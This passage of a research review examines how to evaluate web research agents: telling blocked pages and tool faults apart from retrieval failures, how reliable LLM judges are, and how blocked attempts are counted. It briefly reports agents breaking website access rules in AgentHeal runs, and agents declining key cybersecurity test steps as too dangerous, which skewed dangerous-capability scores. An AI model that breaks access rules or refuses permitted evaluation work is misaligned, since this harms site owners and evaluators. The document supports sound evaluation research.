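*Search, Inspect, Fetch* applies the third, fourth and fifth steps by hand to five wrong answers. In three of them, no page with the answer appeared in any search result. In the fourth, the agent had to name a mosque. Three of the four pages with the answer were in its results, but it opened two sections of a different page. In the fifth, the agent opened the section containing the answer but named the wrong colour. The first two steps are additions meant to catch tool faults before they are mistaken for retrieval failures.

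A retrieval failure still has two possible causes, a weak search tool or weak queries. Holding the retriever fixed helps to separate them. Liu and Zhu's six agents all used the same retriever, but the average share of gold documents they found ranged from 52.0% to 78.7%, so the gap must come from how they searched. Swapping the search tool while keeping the agent the same tests the other cause.

Nobody has labelled every useful page on the live web, so the third step requires judgment. Liu and Zhu ran four of the agents on 200 BrowseComp questions with live search and had a language model decide whether each agent had gathered enough evidence. By that measure, 68% to 88% of the errors were retrieval failures.

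### Language models as transcript readers

One run can fill hundreds of pages, so researchers often have a language model read the transcripts. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents*, a 2026 workshop paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, uses GPT-5 for this. It divides errors into system-level ones, such as malformed calls and blocked pages, and task-level ones, such as vague queries and stopping too early. The table shows the system-level results for the agent MiroThinker-30B on about 100 questions from each benchmark.

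| Benchmark | Steps | Steps with a system-level error | Blocked pages | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | 4,666 | 24.9% | 392 | 17% |
| BrowseComp-ZH | 6,170 | 21.2% | 437 | 42% |
| GAIA, text only | 4,362 | 72.1% | 30 | 63% |
| XBench-DS (Chinese search questions) | 4,376 | 37.2% | 268 | 73% |

MiroThinker made by far the most system-level errors on GAIA, yet its accuracy there was nearly four times its accuracy on BrowseComp. It often recovered from errors, for example by choosing the right tool on the next attempt, so an error count doesn't show how much the errors lowered the score. On BrowseComp, blocked pages made up a third of the error steps, but some of those pages may have been irrelevant and others may have held the only copy of the answer.

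The method is better at finding obvious tool faults than silent ones. It identifies blocked pages by signs such as a 403 error or a captcha, so it would probably miss a page that loaded its menus but not its article. GPT-5 classified task-level errors using the question, the correct answer and a cleaned transcript, but its prompt had no category for faulty tools. In one published example, GPT-5 noted that the transcript contained no snippets or page text, but still attributed the failure to ineffective queries. That may be right, but nobody can rule out an outage without the search tool's replies.

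The paper cites the close match between the share of error-free transcripts and the share of correct answers as support for its categories. For MiroThinker on BrowseComp, both were 17%. This is weak support because GPT-5 had the correct answer and could mark a transcript as a failure just because its answer was wrong.

### How reliable are the readers?

Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Time to REFLECT*, tested the judges. They took records of research agents' work and inserted one error of a known type at a known place, such as an invented finding or a wrong date in a search. Two people checked each pair of original and altered records. A judge then scored the two versions separately and passed if it gave the original a higher score.

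The best of 14 judges passed on 45.7% of the reasoning errors, 54.5% of the tool-use errors and 47.5% of the errors in final reports. A judge fails if it gives the flawed and unflawed versions the same score, so one that never notices an error gets zero, not the 50% expected from a coin toss. Qwen3-32B scored zero on the reasoning errors, presumably because it kept giving equal scores. Most judges may therefore fail more often by missing errors than by preferring the flawed version.

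Judging one step at a time worked better. GPT-5.4 passed the test on 37.1% of the reasoning errors when it scored the whole record, and on 55.7% when it scored only the altered step with the steps before it. But this version of the test gives the judge the step that contains the error. In practice, the judge would have to score every step and might raise false alarms. Current models may do better than those in the study, which include GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 but none from the second half of 2026.

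The results are less informative about tool faults than about agents' mistakes. Only one of the ten error types in the agents' working records closely resembles a tool fault. In that type, which accounts for 28 of the 272 pairs, a tool returns content outside the scope of the call. The judge also doesn't have to name the cause, which is harder than noticing that one record is worse.

An example from *Time to REFLECT* shows how hard it is to tell a tool fault from weak reasoning. An agent investigating a question about fruit-fly genes repeatedly tried to open the same paper on PubMed, ScienceDirect and other sites, and kept getting a message that the content was inaccessible. *Time to REFLECT* classes this as a reasoning error because the agent got stuck in a loop. A better agent would have looked for another source, but a working fetch tool would also have prevented the loop. A diagnosis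 should record both causes.

Kapoor and colleagues used a language model to search 1,634 transcripts for such problems. In roughly 40% of failed tasks, the agent encountered at least one barrier in its environment, such as a crashing browser or a missing file. Two of the three benchmarks involved programming, not web research, so the figure may not hold for deep-research agents. The presence of a barrier also doesn't prove that it caused the failure.

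They also checked a sample of the flagged transcripts by hand, which shows how many flags were false alarms. Finding what the model missed requires reading some unflagged transcripts too. Reading transcripts early can also save money. Kapoor and colleagues had already paid for a full set of runs when they discovered that one harness had been showing agents actual benchmark examples.

### Replaying a run

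A tester can check a suspected cause by changing it and letting the agent continue. *When Failures Propagate* (2026) uses records complete enough to resume a run from an earlier point. It introduces a known fault, such as deleting the retrieved evidence or adding a false statement, lets the agent try to recover, and then evaluates any diagnosis of what went wrong.

The same method could work in reverse on a real failure. The tester would return to the point where a website blocked the agent, supply the missing page, and resume the run several times with the page and several times without it. If the agent usually answers correctly only with the page, the block probably caused the failure. If it fails just as often with the page, repairing the fetch tool wouldn't have corrected the answer. This reverse test is a proposal, and it requires a saved copy of the blocked page.

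## How should blocked and failed attempts be counted and reported?

When a transcript shows that a website blocked an attempt, the tester can count the attempt as a failure, exclude it, or run it again. Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks, websites block it on 20, and it gets 56 of the other 80 right.

| Policy | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Count the blocked attempts as failures | 56 / 100 | 56% |
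| Exclude them | 56 / 80 | 70% |
| Run them again and get 10 more right | 66 / 100 | 66% |

The scores in every row are calculated correctly, but they measure different things. The 56% is how often the agent finished a task with these tools on this network, which matters most to a customer with the same set-up. The 70% is how often it succeeded when websites didn't block it. The 66% comes closest to what it could do on the whole set without blocks, if the reruns weren't blocked too. If none of the 20 reruns were blocked, the agent got only half of them right, so those tasks were probably harder than the rest. If six were blocked again, it got 10 of the other 14 right (71%), about the same as on the first 80.

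When a rerun isn't possible, the tester can at least give a range. The agent might have got none of the 20 blocked tasks right, or all of them, so its score without blocks would lie between 56% and 76%.

The policy can also change which of two agents scores higher. Suppose websites block a second agent on only five tasks, and it gets 60 of the other 95 right. It beats the first agent 60% to 56% if blocked tasks count as failures, but loses 63% to 70% if the tester excludes them.

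### Why exclusion is biased

Excluding blocked tasks gives a fair estimate only if the agent would have done as well on them as on the rest. There is little reason to expect that, because blocks cluster by subject and by the company that delivers the page. Gundelach and colleagues argue that testers can't correct for this when choosing sites, because they don't know which company serves a site until they visit it. That seems too pessimistic for a fixed list of websites, since the same study used public address records to identify the companies serving most of a million domains. But it is a problem for research agents, because nobody knows in advance which sites they will choose.

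Excluding blocked attempts also tends to remove long questions, because they require more pages. If each page has a 5% chance of being blocked, independently of the others, an agent has a 40% chance of hitting at least one block on a question that requires ten pages and a 10% chance on one that requires two. If a test has 50 of these long questions, of which the agent can answer 40%, and 50 of the short ones, of which it can answer 80%, its true score is 60%. Excluding every question with a block leaves about 30 long questions and 45 short ones, which raises the score to 64%.

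A larger bias arises if the tester looks for blocks only in failed runs. In the first example, suppose websites actually blocked at least one page on 40 tasks, and the agent worked around the block on 20 and failed the other 20. Excluding only those 20 failures gives a score of 70%. Excluding all 40 tasks gives 36 right out of 60, or 60%. The tester should therefore apply the same definition of a blocked attempt to right and wrong answers, and preferably write it down before seeing the scores.

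### What a rerun can and can't fix

Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's (UK AISI) testing software, has settings that roughly match the three policies. According to UK AISI's *Handling Errors*, one error stops the whole evaluation by default. Testers can instead tolerate some errors and leave those attempts unscored, score what the agent produced before the error, or retry.

Retries can bias the result too. If a bug affects only certain kinds of question, the agent gets extra chances on those questions. UK AISI therefore advises testers to check whether the retried attempts have significantly different results from the rest.

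These settings respond only to errors that reach Inspect as errors, so the tester has to find silent failures separately.

Repeating an attempt also does little good if the cause of the failure remains, as it usually does when a site blocks an AI agent by name. A rerun makes more sense after an outage has ended or with a saved copy of the missing page.

If a run has a fixed time limit, a slow service can use up the agent's time. UK AISI says that Inspect's "working limit" doesn't count time spent waiting for a connection to the model or retrying a request after a rate limit.

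### What published results did

Researchers often publish results without stating how they counted blocked attempts. In their audit of WebVoyager, Akkil and colleagues found that captchas counted as failures in three of 11 results, while the policy for the other eight was not stated. The three scored 53%, 73.2% and 81.2%. The six highest scores, all 82% or more, were among the other eight. Readers can't tell whether a lenient policy raised some of these scores.

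Some testers also removed tasks. The developers of Browser Use, a web agent, dropped 55 tasks as "impossible" and reported 89% on the remaining 588. That is about 523 tasks, or 81% of the original 643. Akkil and colleagues considered many of the 55 merely difficult. The developers also reviewed by hand only the tasks that their automatic grader marked as failed or unclear, so they could find wrongly marked failures but not wrongly marked successes. Akkil and colleagues recommend formally removing a task once it becomes impossible and updating every earlier score.

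Their revised benchmark, Emergence WebVoyager, has three rules for human help and retries:

1. A person may step in only when a captcha appears on a website that the task requires.
2. The tester may retry only when the failure clearly has an outside cause, such as a captcha, a rate limit or a temporary outage.
3. The tester may not retry after the agent's own errors in reasoning, execution or navigation, including bugs in its software.

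Each task in this version names the website the agent must use, and an answer from anywhere else counts as a failure. An agent that is blocked by a captcha therefore can't switch to another source, which makes human help more reasonable than it would be in a test of open web research.

Under these rules, OpenAI's Operator completed 68.6% of 535 tasks, compared with the 87% OpenAI had reported on WebVoyager. The tasks, grading and rules all changed, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of blocking. Akkil and colleagues replaced easy tasks with harder ones, and people graded the runs by written criteria. They couldn't establish how OpenAI graded its runs, which tasks it removed or how it handled captchas. They also don't report how many blocks, retries or human interventions occurred in their own test. They work at Emergence AI, which makes a competing web agent.

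Operator's success rate was 100% on Apple's website and 35% on Booking.com. Blocking could explain the lower rate, since travel sites often refuse automated visitors, but searching for a hotel by date and price may also be harder than looking up a phone.

### Is coping with a broken tool part of the ability?

One argument for counting blocks as failures is that they are common on the real web. A person who finds a dead link looks for another copy, and an agent that gives up is a worse researcher. On this view, excluding blocked tasks removes the situations in which a good agent would outperform a poor one.

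The opposing argument is that some barriers have nothing to do with skill. Captchas exist to keep programs out, and Akkil and colleagues call it unrealistic and ethically problematic to expect agents to get past them on their own. If no other source has the fact, even the best agent can only report that it couldn't find the fact. Giving that agent the same zero as one that invented an answer hides an important difference.

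In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) trace part of the dispute to what people want to measure. For example, a tight limit on how much text an agent may process makes the score inaccurate if the test is meant to measure a general ability. If the test is meant to measure one particular set-up, the score is accurate but may not apply elsewhere. They class missing tools as a threat to the score's accuracy, and captchas as a limit on what an agent can do in practice.

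Blocked pages should count in a product's score but not in a comparison of how two models reason. A test of search skill would have to record whether another legitimate source was available, and most benchmarks don't.

### Scoring recovery separately

A test can avoid much of this dispute by building in the barriers and scoring the agent's response. *AgentHeal* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) does this with a simulated web and 225 user requests, each in three versions. In the first, the requested page opens normally. In the second, it is blocked, but a legitimate copy or another version exists elsewhere. In the third, the agent can find only misleading look-alikes or nothing. The barriers last for the whole run, so retrying doesn't help.

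The correct response depends on the version of the task. In the first version, an exact copy exists, and the agent should answer from it. In the second, only a different text exists, such as an early draft of a paper, and the agent may use it but must say so. In the third, there is no legitimate source, and the agent should give no answer and explain what blocked it, or ask the user for help when only the user can open the page. An agent that always answers or always declines therefore can't pass all three. An agent that breaks a website's access rules gets no credit, even for a correct answer, and the benchmark reports the rate of such violations separately.

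The table gives results for four of the 13 models in the simulated web. "Recovered" is the share of second-version tasks in which the agent got the information from a legitimate source without breaking the rules. "Honest reports" is the share of third-version tasks the agent handled correctly.

| Model | Success, no barrier | Success, barrier | Recovered | Honest reports | Runs with a violation |
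|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 95.6% | 55.8% | 48.7% | 78.2% | 7.1% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 92.9% | 57.8% | 52.0% | 68.4% | 11.0% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 79.9% | 56.9% | 27.6% | 88.0% | 5.5% |
| MiniMax 3.1 Flash | 99.1% | 27.1% | 42.7% | 19.1% | 28.7% |
| Average of all 13 | 89.4% | 43.7% | 35.2% | 58.0% | 11.0% |

MiniMax had the highest score of all 13 models without barriers and the second lowest with them. A tester who excluded every blocked task would have ranked it first. DeepSeek and Claude Haiku had almost the same success rate with barriers, but DeepSeek was much better at finding another source, while Haiku was much better at admitting that there wasn't one. A company might reasonably prefer either model, but it couldn't choose between them from that success rate alone.

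The fall from 89.4% to 43.7% doesn't show how much blocking lowers an ordinary benchmark score. Every task behind the second figure had a barrier on the page the user asked for, and Liu and colleagues deliberately made the look-alikes easier to find than the real copies. When they replayed 180 barriers recorded on real websites, average success was 63.4%, and agents recovered on 70.1% of the tasks where recovery was possible. But the agents also broke access rules more often, in 17.7% of runs. Most of the 13 models were small or fast, so stronger agents may do better.

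Some of the weakness came from the instructions. When Liu and colleagues added the access rules and a checklist for the final answer to DeepSeek's prompt, its success with barriers rose from 57.8% to 70.7%, and violations fell from 11.0% to 8.3%. The advice to refresh the page had a similar effect on GPT-4o in one of the WAREX tests. A report on how well an agent copes with blocks should therefore include any instructions in the prompt for handling them.

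### When a low score gives false reassurance

The way blocked attempts are counted matters more when the test is for a dangerous ability. Suppose a developer has promised extra safeguards for any model that completes at least 60% of a set of dangerous tasks. The model in the first example scores below that threshold if blocks count as failures (56%) and above it after the reruns (66%). A faulty tool would have made the model look safer than it is, and somebody with a better tool could still misuse it.

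For this reason, guidelines from METR (2024), a research group that tests AI models for such abilities, treat many tool faults as "spurious" failures, which can change the score greatly, have little to do with the model's underlying ability, and are easy to fix. They include crashed runs, broken tools, and services that detect an agent as a bot and block it. METR recommends fixing the problem and rerunning the task, patching it and continuing from that point, or counting the run as a success. In the first example, counting all 20 blocked runs as successes gives 76%, the top of the possible range.

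METR also says that evaluators shouldn't use their discretion over exclusions and reruns to lower the total score, and that a significantly lower score afterwards is evidence of gaming. A commercial benchmark needs a safeguard against inflated scores instead, because a developer who wants a high score has a reason to rerun only failures.

METR always treats failures caused by bugs in the agent's software as spurious, while Akkil and colleagues' Emergence WebVoyager rules forbid a retry after such a bug. METR's position makes sense for assessing misuse, because someone who wants to misuse the model can repair the bug. The ban on retries makes sense for assessing a product, because a customer has to live with the bug.

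METR doesn't excuse every tool fault. If a browsing tool fails to show an important part of one page, METR calls the problem a "tradeoff", because a fix for that page may not help with others. The evaluator may fix such faults during the test, or try to fix them on practice tasks and count any that remain as failures. METR describes its 2024 recommendations as informed guesses and hadn't tested its categories.

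Two measured cases show that errors outside the model can make it look weaker than it is. Kirgis and colleagues mention a scoring bug that caused a 16% underestimate of Claude Sonnet 4.5's performance on HCAST, METR's set of software tasks. In their own study of an airline customer service benchmark, faulty and ambiguous tasks led them to underestimate by nearly 50% how reliably the best agents succeeded on repeated attempts. Neither case involved a blocked website, so they don't show how much blocking adds to the problem.

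### What evaluators advise

Official guidance covers finding faults more fully than scoring them. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) brings together practices from UK AISI, METR, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and others. When the goal is to measure an ability, it advises evaluators to deal first with problems in the environment, such as missing tools, because these can distort the measurement. It also suggests reading the transcripts of runs that had tool errors, came close to a limit, or succeeded in suspiciously few steps.

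Their main example is a test of cybersecurity skills. The scores were unexpectedly low, so the evaluators checked the transcripts and found that agents had sometimes declined key steps as too dangerous or stopped halfway. A simple search for phrases such as "sorry" missed many of these cases. Evaluators may hope for a low score on a dangerous task, so they should check the tools even when they get the result they wanted.

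CAISI's *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations* also recommends using AI tools to look for measurement problems in transcripts, especially as agents take on longer tasks.

The most official advice comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). The network's ten members include the UK, the US and the EU. The document advises evaluators to start with small trial runs, read the transcripts of failed runs, document any faults, decide whether to rerun the affected parts, and record what they did. It doesn't specify when a fault justifies a rerun or how to score an attempt that stays blocked. Its scope formally excludes tests of agents, although it states that many of its practices apply to them. CAISI's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which invited comments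 on a draft US guide until 31 March 2026, describes consistent practices as only beginning to emerge.

### What to publish with a score

Researchers who measure the web have the same reporting problem. Only 5% of the studies that Gundelach and colleagues reviewed gave a figure for how often websites blocked their browsers. Gundelach and colleagues recommend publishing that figure along with the browser, its version and its display mode, and Zhang recommends reporting what each fetch returned instead of relying on its status code. Combined with the evaluators' advice, this gives a short list for deep-research agents:

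- the set-up that the harness records with each transcript, such as the date, location, services and settings
- the rule for blocked and failed attempts, including any human help, and whether the tester set it before the run
- the number of refusals, silent failures and other tool errors, and the number of attempts excluded or rerun
- the outcome of each question before and after any rerun, with blocked attempts marked
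- the full transcripts, including the grader's

Kapoor and colleagues published the logs of all 21,730 of their runs, so doing so is feasible even for a large study. These logs can leak a benchmark's answers, but testers can encrypt the logs, as OpenAI does with BrowseComp's questions.

If a report gives the outcome of each task, readers can apply whichever counting policy suits their purpose. A complete result for the first example might read: "The agent completed 56 of 100 tasks correctly on the first attempt, and 20 were blocked. None of those 20 was blocked when rerun, and the agent completed 10 of them correctly, for a total of 66."
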